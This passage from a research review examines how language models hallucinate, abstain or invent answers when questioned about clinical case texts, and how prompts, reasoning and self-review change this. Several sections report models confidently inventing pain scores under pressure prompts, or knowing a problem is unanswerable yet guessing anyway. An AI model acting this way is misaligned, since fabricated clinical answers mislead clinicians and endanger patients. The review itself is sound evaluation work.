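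Some disagreements reflect different standards rather than mistakes. Afrasyab suggests that one clinician may want a model to ask for the missing information before giving any advice, while another may accept conditional advice that states the uncertainty. More reviewers could show how common each view is, but they couldn't settle which one a hospital should adopt or how much inference a grading standard should allow.

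The best language model judges sometimes agree with physicians almost as closely as physicians agree with each other. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians grade flashcard answers as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer. The average kappa between each physician and the majority of the other nine was 0.709, and the kappa between the best model judge and the whole panel was 0.694.

However, the physicians were more willing than the models to say they couldn't judge an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers, and the best one never did. A study therefore can't rely on a model judge to pick out the difficult cases for human review.

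### What would justify relying on a judge

The evidence needed depends on how a study or hospital will use the judge.

| Use | What validation has to show |
|---|---|
| Choosing claims for a person to review | The judge misses few unsupported claims |
| Estimating how often a model errs | Both of the judge's error rates, with wrongful flags measured precisely |
| Comparing models | The judge's error rates are similar for each model |
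| Blocking answers automatically | Few misses and few wrongful flags on the hospital's own texts |

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge model against physicians separately for each criterion. For case texts, the criteria would be contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions and wrongful refusals. Separate validation matters because a judge that is good at finding additions may miss nearly every omission.

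The validation sample must also contain enough errors. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a judge and clinicians agreed in all 30 assessments of hallucination, but both gave a pass every time, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge can catch a hallucination. By the rule of three, a judge would have to catch about 30 independent examples of one type of error without a miss to show that it probably catches at least 90% of errors of that type.

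## What instructions to decline have changed in tests

To measure the effect of an instruction to decline, researchers must put the same questions to the same model with and without it, and count the wrongful refusals and omissions it causes as well as the inventions it prevents. Few studies have done all of this. Hintsanen's test of an instruction on its own did, but it used only 50 general questions. The larger medical studies used realistic texts, but they changed several things at once or left out one of the two counts.

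### Eighteen versions of a note-writing system

The most thorough human checking was done on a related task, writing a clinical note from a consultation transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, nearly all from a public collection of mock GP consultations. GPT-4 wrote the notes in all but one experiment, which assessed notes written by clinicians. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors also checked the transcripts for relevant facts missing from the notes.

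The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, and the transcript did not support 191 of them (1.47%). The reviewers classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. They also found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major. That is about one hallucination for every two or three notes and nearly four omissions per note.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, some much worse than others, so it doesn't describe any one prompt. Three of the experiments show how much the counts changed.

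| | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was new | A structured prompt | A revised template and style guide | A step that listed the facts first |
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The prompts in experiments 3 and 8 both told GPT-4 to add nothing that the transcript didn't mention and to return "[NOT MENTIONED]" where there was nothing to report. Because the fallback wording was the same in both, it can't explain why major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1.

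Much else changed between the two prompts. Experiment 8 dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death" and a ban on linking conditions to causes. It used a different template and added a longer style guide, which asked for important negative findings, exact quantities and medicines in a fixed format. It also told the model to mark a medical problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Asgari and colleagues credit the structured prompt, the style guide and the "unknown" label together. The label is a kind of fallback wording, but it applied only to whether a listed problem was active, suspected, confirmed or past.

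The counts of major hallucinations are also very small. If each of the five had been equally likely to occur in either experiment, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is harder to attribute to chance, and it makes sense because most of the new style rules asked for more content. Compared with the company's original prompt, experiment 8 had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

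The revised prompt also contained conflicting instructions. It instructed the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing, to leave out empty sections, and to always document whether the patient had drug allergies. If nobody had raised allergies in the consultation, the last instruction would make the model more likely to write "no known drug allergies".

In another series, experiments 6 to 11, GPT-4 filled in fixed fields for record software. All four prompts also contained "[NOT MENTIONED]". Major omissions fell from 61 in the first to none in the last, while hallucinations only fell from 4 to 3. Prompts with the same fallback phrase therefore produced very different results, depending on the rest of the prompt.

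Changes that sound safe can increase hallucinations. In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first extracted separate facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them, and major hallucinations rose to 25, nearly a third of all those in the study. Facts may be easier to misread without the surrounding conversation, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose own product supplied the original prompts, and the GPT-4 version was from June 2023. The task also differs from question answering, because a model writing a note can skip a missing fact, while a model asked directly about penicillin has to give some reply. A note can still contain the equivalent of a wrongful refusal. If the model wrote "[NOT MENTIONED]" beside something the patient did say, that would count as an omission.

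### Warning a model about false findings

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison for false premises in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, sign or condition, such as "serum neurostatin", a blood test that doesn't exist (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). They gave the cases to six models with default settings, with a mitigating prompt, and with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero the model picks the most probable one.

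A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

| | Without the mitigating prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |

Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve results. This would be expected if elaborating on the detail is the model's most probable response, because removing randomness would then only make the error more consistent.

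According to HealthDay, the prompt told the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty, which is almost the opposite of "use only the case text". The fabricated test was in the case text, so a model that repeated its result would be giving a grounded answer, and only the explanation of what the result meant would be unsupported. To reject the test, the model had to use its general medical knowledge. A prompt to rely only on the case text could make this error more likely, although the study didn't test one.

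The group later repeated the test with GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o had. A single mitigating prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, removing about 88% of GPT-5's errors, compared with 57% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 was apparently able to recognise most of the fabrications but adopted them unless prompted to be careful.

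It is unknown whether the warning also makes models dismiss genuine findings. All 300 cases in the first study contained a fabrication, so a model that doubted every unusual finding would have scored perfectly. In a clinic, nearly all the unusual tests in a patient's notes are real. A fair test would mix fabricated details with rare but genuine ones and count how often the warning made a model dismiss the genuine ones.

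The group's 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* examined what makes models accept false claims. It covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The claims came from social media, 300 invented cases, and real discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. They posed each claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority.

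Models accepted false medical statements more often in discharge notes than in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Larger models tended to be less susceptible, but *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* mentions exceptions. A case text looks much more like a discharge note than a social media post, so an instruction to question it has to overcome models' tendency to accept clinical prose. The study tested false statements rather than missing information, so it provides little evidence about whether a model will detect that an allergy history is absent.

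### When the user insists on an answer

Most case texts leave some doubt about whether a skilled reader could infer the answer. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, removed that doubt by using recordings of 51 people who read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. At intervals, the speakers said how much pain they felt. The transcripts of the neutral sentences contained no information about pain, so any pain score based on them was invented.

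Before testing any language model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether a speaker was in pain, once from the sound of the voice and once from the words. Given a pair of recordings, one with pain and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 62% of the time from sound and 49% of the time from words, where 49% is no better than guessing.

Seven models then had to rate the pain from 1 to 10 or abstain. With cooperative prompts, six abstained on at least 99% of the neutral transcripts. When the speaker had stated a number, all seven extracted it at least 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that recent models can decline when a short text plainly lacks the answer, with few wrongful refusals.

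The output format offered every model an "abstain" field. One prompt also included the statement that abstaining was "fully acceptable and often correct", while another left this out. Six models behaved almost identically under both prompts. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, abstained on 91% of the neutral transcripts with the explicit permission and 58% without it. An instruction to decline may therefore help weaker models most, although stronger models had little room to improve because the test used an obviously irrelevant sentence about a canoe.

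The researchers next tested prompts that put pressure on the model. In an authority prompt, they told the model to help a physician who needed a rating immediately, and added that "refusing or abstaining is not an option". They used three phrasings for each kind of pressure and treated them as equivalent. The table gives the results for the authority prompts on 51 neutral transcripts. A confident invention is a pain score that the model gave with a confidence of at least 0.7.

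| Model | Average abstention | Range across three phrasings | Confident inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 92–100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 90–100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 29–100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14–92% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 18–100% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 29–45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0–45% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 abstained on all 51 transcripts with one phrasing and on only about 9 with another. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the phrasings, such as how firmly each ruled out abstaining. A researcher who tried only one phrasing could have reported either that the model completely resisted pressure to answer or that it mostly gave in. The results of every study here that tested only one version of an instruction may likewise depend on its wording.

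A model that gave a score under this prompt was also following the user's instructions. The test therefore measured how models respond when the user's demand conflicts with the evidence. This conflict will arise in practice whenever a system prompt includes the instruction "reply 'not mentioned'" and a hurried clinician types "just give me the dose".

De and Pavuluri consider confident invention the real failure and treat a low-confidence score as a hedge. In their follow-up test of forced answers, GPT-5.2 gave a pain score of 1 every time, and its average stated confidence under the authority prompts was 0.27. The distinction is useful only if the reader sees the confidence, because if the software stores just the score, the record will show a patient in almost no pain. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were worse, since their stated confidence gave no warning. One forced answer rated the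 transcript "10 inches" as a pain score of 10 with full confidence.

### Declining when unsure

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used real hospital records to test a standing instruction to answer when confident and decline when not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions for a US registry of heart procedures, and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones. For each question, the models received the types of document that experienced abstractors had judged relevant. Two certified abstractors independently answered the same questions and agreed on about 98% of them before settling the rest.

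The main phase produced 4,214 responses about 25 patients. The models declined to answer 43 times (1%). They matched the abstractors exactly in 87% of responses and partly in 2%, and gave a wrong answer in 9%.

That comes to nearly 400 wrong answers and 43 refusals. Even if every refused question would have been answered wrongly, declining prevented only about a tenth of the potential errors. The true share is probably lower, because a model will sometimes decline when it would have been right.

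The abstractors had sorted the questions in advance by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. Average accuracy was 96% for the simplest questions, about whether the patient had received a drug or had a particular complication, and 62% for questions about the timing of events. Refusals rose only from 0.2% to 4.9%, far less than errors did.

The published accuracy, precision and recall make it possible to work out what happened on individual questions.

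| Question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the patient go to the catheterisation laboratory? | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| When did the patient arrive? | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| When was the patient discharged? | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Was bypass surgery planned after discharge? | 17 | 1 | 6 |

On the two worst questions, the models were wrong for 42 of 50 patients and never declined. Arrival times often differ between the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nursing record, so the information was present but conflicting. The instruction "decline when not confident" alone relies on the model to detect the conflict and treat it as a reason for doubt. An instruction to report conflicting entries would be more specific.

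The results were different for the bypass question, where the models declined for 6 of 24 patients and made one mistake. The abstractors had found an answer for all six patients, so by their standard every refusal was wrong. But the models received only selected documents, and some of the refusals may have been correct for that text.

Matheson and colleagues suggest that training that rewards guessing could explain the pattern. They did not run the same questions without the instruction to decline, so the study can't show whether the instruction made any difference, only that a model can be told plainly to decline and still answer almost everything. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study and employed the abstractors, and the other two advise the company.

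Two differences between the tests could explain why the pain and registry results seem to conflict. A sentence about a canoe contains nothing that resembles a pain score, whereas a hospital record contains several times that could each be the arrival time. The pain prompts also specified when to abstain, namely when the transcript had no evidence of pain, while the registry prompt referred only to confidence. A missing allergy history probably falls between the two cases, because the text has no allergy entry to copy but does include a ceftriaxone prescription from which a model might guess.

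### What extra caution costs

An instruction can reduce the number of invented answers simply by making a model decline more often, whether or not the text has the answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models answered true-or-false and multiple-choice questions with and without an added "Unknown" option. Adding the option raised abstention by 34.5 percentage points.

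The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with random words, and the abstention rate changed by only 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. Much of the abstention therefore came from the presence of an extra option, whatever its wording. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, so a model's own explanation is unlikely to show which refusals were wrongful.

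More caution does not always reduce accuracy. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) used non-medical questions to test a method for getting reasoning models to decline to answer. With only the method's "instructional guidance" in use, three models improved as follows.

| Model | Correct refusals, before and after | Invented answers, before and after | Accuracy on answerable questions, before and after |
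|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9%, 43.3% | 27.8%, 18.3% | 61.9%, 61.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1%, 49.7% | 25.0%, 16.2% | 69.7%, 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, 73.6% | 16.6%, 13.7% | 60.9%, 62.7% |

Correct refusals rose by 26 to 29 points, and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Invented answers fell by only 3 to 10 points. Most of the new refusals replaced responses that had neither declined nor invented an answer, so the rise in refusals overstates how many invented answers the guidance prevented. The guidance was part of a larger method, so adding a sentence to an ordinary prompt may not have the same effect.

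An instruction to decline might cut the invention rate from 40% to 10% but raise the wrongful refusal rate from 2% to 6% (hypothetical figures). Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the case text can't answer.

| Unanswerable questions per 1,000 | Inventions prevented | Wrongful refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 38 |
| 250 | 75 | 30 |
| 500 | 150 | 20 |

A clinician who asks mostly about facts in the text would get more than two extra refusals for each invented answer prevented. That could still be worthwhile, since false refusals are easier to catch than invented answers, but not if clinicians got used to refusals and stopped checking.

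### Testing the fallback wording alone

No published study seems to have compared "not relevant" with other fallback wordings on questions about a case text. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used a task that would suit this comparison, in which models answered questions about medical notes. They told the models to answer only from the note, give a short justification, and say if they had no justification. But they were studying misspelt and missing words and never varied these instructions, so the results don't show what effect the instructions had.

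The closest medical test of wording is *CLEAR* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions and phrased the option to decline as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". "None of the Above" is the right answer when the correct option is missing, so a model can choose it with complete confidence. "I don't know" describes the model's own knowledge, and "I need assistance" is a request. None of these options means that a patient's notes lack a fact. Choosing from a visible list is also easier than deciding to decline in free text.

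A fallback instruction has two parts, the condition for declining and the words to use. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) varied the condition and kept the reply the same. The instruction was to answer "ABSTAIN" if unsure in one prompt, and if none of the choices was correct in another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which used questions about images, varied how much pressure the prompt put on the model. Its strongest prompt included a claim that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes. A comparison of fallback wordings has to keep both the condition and the pressure constant.

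The experiment could use 60 case texts, each with five questions that it answers and five that it doesn't. Every prompt would contain the same sentence, "If the case text does not contain the answer, reply with exactly these words", followed by one of these endings:

- "Not mentioned in the case text"
- "Unknown"
- "Not available"
- "I am not sure"
- "Not relevant"
- a meaningless code, such as "Reply 7"

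Another prompt would omit the sentence. The code "Reply 7" is included because random words worked almost as well as "Unknown" in the multiple-choice experiment. If the code did as well as "Not mentioned in the case text", the model would be responding to the instruction and not to the meaning of the phrase.

The questions should also vary in importance, because "not relevant" may fail in a way that the other wordings don't.

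| | Clinically important | Clinically minor |
|---|---|---|
| In the case text | Which antibiotics did he receive? | On which day did he go home? |
| Not in the case text | Is he allergic to penicillin? | Did he have a window bed? |

If a model takes "not relevant" literally, it may avoid the phrase when asked about a penicillin allergy, which plainly matters for a man on antibiotics, and invent a "no" instead. It may also answer "not relevant" when asked for the day of discharge, which is in the text but seems unimportant. The wording would then cause invented answers to important questions and wrongful refusals on minor ones, and an average over all the questions could hide both effects. If the model treats the phrase as a mere label, its error rates should be about the same as with the code.

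Testing every wording on the same questions makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model invents answers to 30 of 300 unanswerable questions under the "not mentioned" wording and to 45 of 300 under "not relevant". If each wording had its own set of questions, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With shared questions, researchers could set aside those that had the same result under both wordings. If the model invented answers to 21 questions under both, that would leave 9 with invented answers only under "not mentioned" and 24 only under "not relevant". A split that uneven would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because questions about the same patient aren't independent.

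The sentence around the fallback also needs several paraphrases. GPT-5.2's abstention ranged from 18% to 100% across phrasings that were supposed to be equivalent, far more than the likely difference between two fallback wordings. With only one sentence per fallback wording, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the sentence around it. Combining each of five paraphrases with every fallback wording would show whether "not relevant" does worse consistently or only in some sentences. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses a similar design for questions about images, keeping each unanswerable question fixed while changing the instructions on how to respond.

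Scoring should distinguish between different kinds of refusal. The judge prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question as abstention. That suits a general test, but it would merge the replies that this experiment compares. Software could match the exact fallback phrase, and people could read the remaining replies. They would need a separate category for replies that both decline and guess, such as "Not mentioned in the case text, but he probably has no allergies".

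A wording that reduces the model's inventions could still mislead the reader. In a second stage, clinicians would see the replies without the case texts and say what they would do next, for example whether they would ask the man about allergies before prescribing amoxicillin. If "not relevant" and "not mentioned" produced equally few inventions, but fewer clinicians asked about allergies after reading "not relevant", then "not mentioned" would be safer.

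## Whether step-by-step reasoning and self-review help

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and other models can be prompted to do the same. This might reduce unsupported answers, because the model can check the case text before answering. Or it might increase them, because the model has more opportunities to add details that aren't in the text and then base later steps on them.

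Both could happen with the question about penicillin. A model might reason as follows:

> The text lists metformin, ceftriaxone and azithromycin. It has no statement about allergies. The answer is not in the text.

Or it might reason like this:

> He received ceftriaxone. Doctors avoid ceftriaxone in patients with a serious penicillin allergy. He is therefore not allergic to penicillin.

The second version is still a guess, but the reasoning makes it look better supported than a bare "no".

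### Asking for written steps on clinical text

In the largest test of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, 82 of 95 models (86%) did worse than when asked for the final answer alone. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages, and scored only the final answer.

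The best models lost little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 44.8 to 43.3 points out of 100 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. Weaker models tended to lose more. Thirteen models improved, but ten of them gained less than a point. The researchers also tested four versions of each pair of prompts on four models, and reasoning lowered the scores every time.

Wu and colleagues blame errors that build up over long reasoning and reasoning that drifts away from the patient's text. They sorted each model's answers by the length of the reasoning and compared them with the direct answers to the same items. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% for the shortest reasoning to 15% for the longest. They also used software to list the medical concepts in the input and in the reasoning, and calculated

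> Overlap = concepts in both ÷ concepts in either
>
> Coverage = concepts in both ÷ concepts in the input

Suppose the software finds seven concepts in the pneumonia case: diabetes, metformin, fever, cough, consolidation and the two antibiotics. The first piece of reasoning above mentions three of them and adds allergy, so its overlap is 3/8 (38%) and its coverage is 3/7 (43%). The second mentions only ceftriaxone and adds penicillin allergy, so its overlap is 1/8 (13%) and its coverage is 1/7 (14%). In the study, reasoning with higher overlap or coverage was associated with smaller losses. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model's reasoning may also depart from the text when the item is already difficult for it.

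Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. The researchers had removed words that also appeared in the input, so these terms were not copied from the notes.

The study's hallucination figures come from a smaller analysis, in which OpenAI's o3 judged the reasoning of four models on one task predicting patient deaths and two diagnosis tasks. It flagged hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's, 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's and 27.5% of the medical model Me-LLaMA 70B's. A clinician checked a sample of 200 and agreed with 97% of the hallucination flags, though that figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations o3 missed. The clinician also found that the models had treated some old conditions as current.

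We can't conclude from these rates that reasoning causes hallucination, because the researchers didn't judge any direct answers for comparison. For the main scores on question answering, the task closest to asking about a case text, Wu and colleagues measured the final answers' word overlap with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether the clinical facts are correct.

Some of the results also suggest that reasoning helps. The researchers tested several Qwen3 models twice, with the built-in "thinking" mode on and off.

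| Model | Thinking off, direct answer | Thinking off, steps requested | Thinking on, direct answer | Thinking on, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

The thinking mode raised the direct-answer scores of all four models by 2 to 6 points. Asking for written steps lowered the scores whether the mode was on or off. The 86% figure therefore applies to prompts that request visible steps, and it is a poor guide to models trained to reason before answering, which now include most of the leading ones.

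### An opposite result on another kind of test

Kim and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the current version of their paper (November 2025), they compare 11 models on seven tasks and report that chain-of-thought prompting reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Of the errors that remained, 64% to 72% came from faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events.

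The prompts probably don't explain the conflict, since Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question and Wu and colleagues used much the same wording. Differences in the models may explain part of it, because Wu and colleagues included dozens of small ones, but step-by-step prompting also had opposite effects on closely related Gemini models in the two studies.

The tasks and measures differ far more. Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a medical hallucination test with no patient record to read. Three of its tasks test reasoning by asking a model to judge whether a suggested exam answer is right, notice that none of the options is correct, or recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test recall of published research, for example by giving an article's title and asking for its web link. In the three reasoning tasks, working through the options is a natural way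 to find the flaw. Many of Wu and colleagues' tasks instead required a model to extract findings from untidy notes and return them in a fixed format, where a long explanation helps less and gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

Neither study settles whether step-by-step reasoning and self-review help when a model answers from a case text. Wu and colleagues used this kind of text but did not measure how often models answered questions that the text left unanswered. Kim and colleagues' tests give a model credit for spotting a bad question, but the model does so from medical knowledge, and it can't use that knowledge to determine whether a particular patient's notes mention an allergy.

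### Reasoning training and the willingness to decline

*AbstentionBench* comes closer to that question. Researchers at Meta gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 collections, mixed with answerable ones. In one example, a dog's prescription is for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight, which is needed to calculate the dose.

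To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often made up the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable problems but generally even less likely to abstain.

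Another comparison, which followed a model called Tülu 3 through successive stages of training, suggests a cause. Abstention fell in the last stage, which rewards answers that software can verify as correct. If all the training problems have an answer, this stage creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* supports this explanation. It found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but often failed to say so.

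The same training can make a model answer more accurately and refuse less often. The Qwen3 models scored higher with thinking on, but they could also have become more likely to invent an allergy history, because Wu and colleagues didn't score the two separately.

The 24% needs some caution because it rests on two pairs of models, and the small Llama model that judged whether replies counted as abstention was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by people. For several of the maths and science sets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, which makes the missing information more obvious than in a case text that never mentions allergies. Reasoning may also help with some false premises. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise sets, though not in general. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, abstention was close to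 zero.

All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025. Tests of newer models rarely isolate the effect of reasoning. Lu and colleagues, for instance, report that Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest overall hallucination rate on their benchmark, 29.1%, but a ranking of different models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a 2026 model with reasoning on and off, using questions that the case text doesn't answer.

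### A model that reviews its own answers

A model can also answer first and check afterwards. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Med-HEAL*, using the 962 questions about discharge summaries in EHRNoteQA. To collect mistakes, they first had BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answer every question in its own words, then used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the reference answers. BioMistral got 614 right (63.8%). Its accuracy was 74.1% when the patient had one discharge summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Combining several stays is harder, but some of the longer records may also have exceeded BioMistral's limit of about 4,000 tokens.

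The researchers call all 348 wrong answers hallucinations. Their six error types are much broader than answers with unsupported claims.

| Error type | Example of a wrong answer | What the record says | Does the answer make an unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Discharged on metoprolol and lisinopril | Also on warfarin and atorvastatin | Not necessarily |
| Fabrication | A nail fixed the fracture | The patient had a hip replacement | Yes |
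| Reasoning failure | The final diagnosis was pneumonia | Pneumonia was the first suspicion, heart failure the final diagnosis | Yes |
| Lack of detail | Potassium was low | Potassium was 3.1 | No |
| Confused stays | Bypass surgery in the second stay | Bypass in the first, valve replacement in the second | Yes |
| Wrong order | Antibiotics started after the culture results | They started two days before | Yes |

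GPT-4o sorted the 348 errors into three broader, overlapping groups, labelling 98.0% as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as fabricated sources. Liao and colleagues conclude that most errors come from failing to combine evidence, and few from pure invention. But "factual error" can cover an invented fact as well as a misread one, so 5.2% probably understates the share of errors that involved invented information.

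One of their examples also raises doubts about GPT-4o as the judge. BioMistral's answer described the wrong operation and gave a fall as the cause of a fracture, when the record gave a drug. GPT-4o correctly marked the answer wrong, but its explanation was about the drug's proper name and how surgeons typically treat such fractures. It judged the answer partly by what is usual, which is also how models produce unsupported answers.

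Three medical students checked 100 of the judgements. They agreed only modestly with one another (κ = 0.287), mainly because a first-year student was stricter than the other two. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 94% of the time, but that verdict is an unreliable standard if the students often disagreed.

The self-review works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The same model rereads the record and its answer and looks for the most serious error. If it finds none, the answer stands.
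3. If it finds one, software searches the collection of BioMistral's mistakes for the case with the most similar discharge summary.
4. The model writes a new answer of two or three sentences, guided by its own criticism and a good answer from the similar case.
5. The model checks the new answer and goes back to the old one if the revision seems worse.

Liao and colleagues compared this with a direct answer and with two chain-of-thought prompts, one to extract evidence before answering and one to answer and then explain. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted.

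| Model | Direct answer | Evidence first | Answer first | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 76.9% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% | 93.4% |

Extracting evidence first slightly lowered accuracy in four of the five models, even though it sounds like the best protection against hallucination. Self-review did better. The researchers report statistically significant gains for DeepSeek (9.0 points), Llama (2.0) and Qwen2.5 (1.2) after correcting for GPT-4o's errors as a judge. BioMistral often failed to follow the instruction to criticise itself and wrote unrelated medical text instead.

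The corrected figures are less reliable than they look. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs an estimate of how often GPT-4o accepts a wrong answer, and the researchers based theirs on only 13 wrong answers, two of which GPT-4o had accepted. BioMistral also improves from 48.1% to 50.4% in the corrected results but gets worse in the uncorrected ones. The formula can't turn a fall into a rise, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or settings. The corrected set gives each model's best result, which would favour the method.

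It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the review itself. The second attempt also had a length limit, an example and a stricter instruction to stay with the discharge summary, and the researchers did not test it without the criticism. The example alone probably wasn't responsible, because adding examples to the first prompt hardly helped. The procedure took roughly three times as long as a direct answer.

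Self-review could help with unanswerable questions because it replaces "Is he allergic to penicillin?" with something closer to "Does the text support the claim that he has no allergies?", which a model may be more likely to answer correctly. But a model that overlooked the missing information the first time can overlook it again. *Med-HEAL* can't show which happens more often, because its scores don't separate unanswerable questions from the rest.

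### Several agents and a stroke decision

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, report a larger improvement. They asked models to choose a treatment for suspected stroke and classify its cause, using cases from two Chinese hospitals and from published reports. Across the models they assessed, dividing the task among several "agents" produced hallucinations in fewer cases than using a single model.

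| | Single model | Multi-agent set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | The case as one paragraph | A structured summary written by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reasoning | Left to the model | Four steps that specialists derived from treatment guidelines |
| Treatment answer | Free text | One of four options |
| Cases with a hallucination | 33.6% | 20.6% |
| Cases with an omission | 38.5% | 24.5% |

The agents therefore had more than extra reasoning to help them. Even the smallest models worked from a summary by DeepSeek-R1, which is many times their size, and the specialists' four steps specified what to look for. Yan and colleagues tested these parts separately only for accuracy, so any of them could have caused the fall in hallucinations. For treatment, the four steps raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over a direct prompt, the fixed options by 3.8 and the summary by 0.6. For the cause of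 the stroke, the summary raised accuracy by 4.1 points and the fixed options lowered it by 5.1.

The counting method may also have contributed. A case counted once however many hallucinations it contained, so a shorter reply had fewer chances to fail. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being unsupported, a reply with 20 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a reply with 11 claims 20% of the time. That would nearly reproduce the published difference even if no single claim were more reliable. The researchers would need to report the rate per claim to rule this out.

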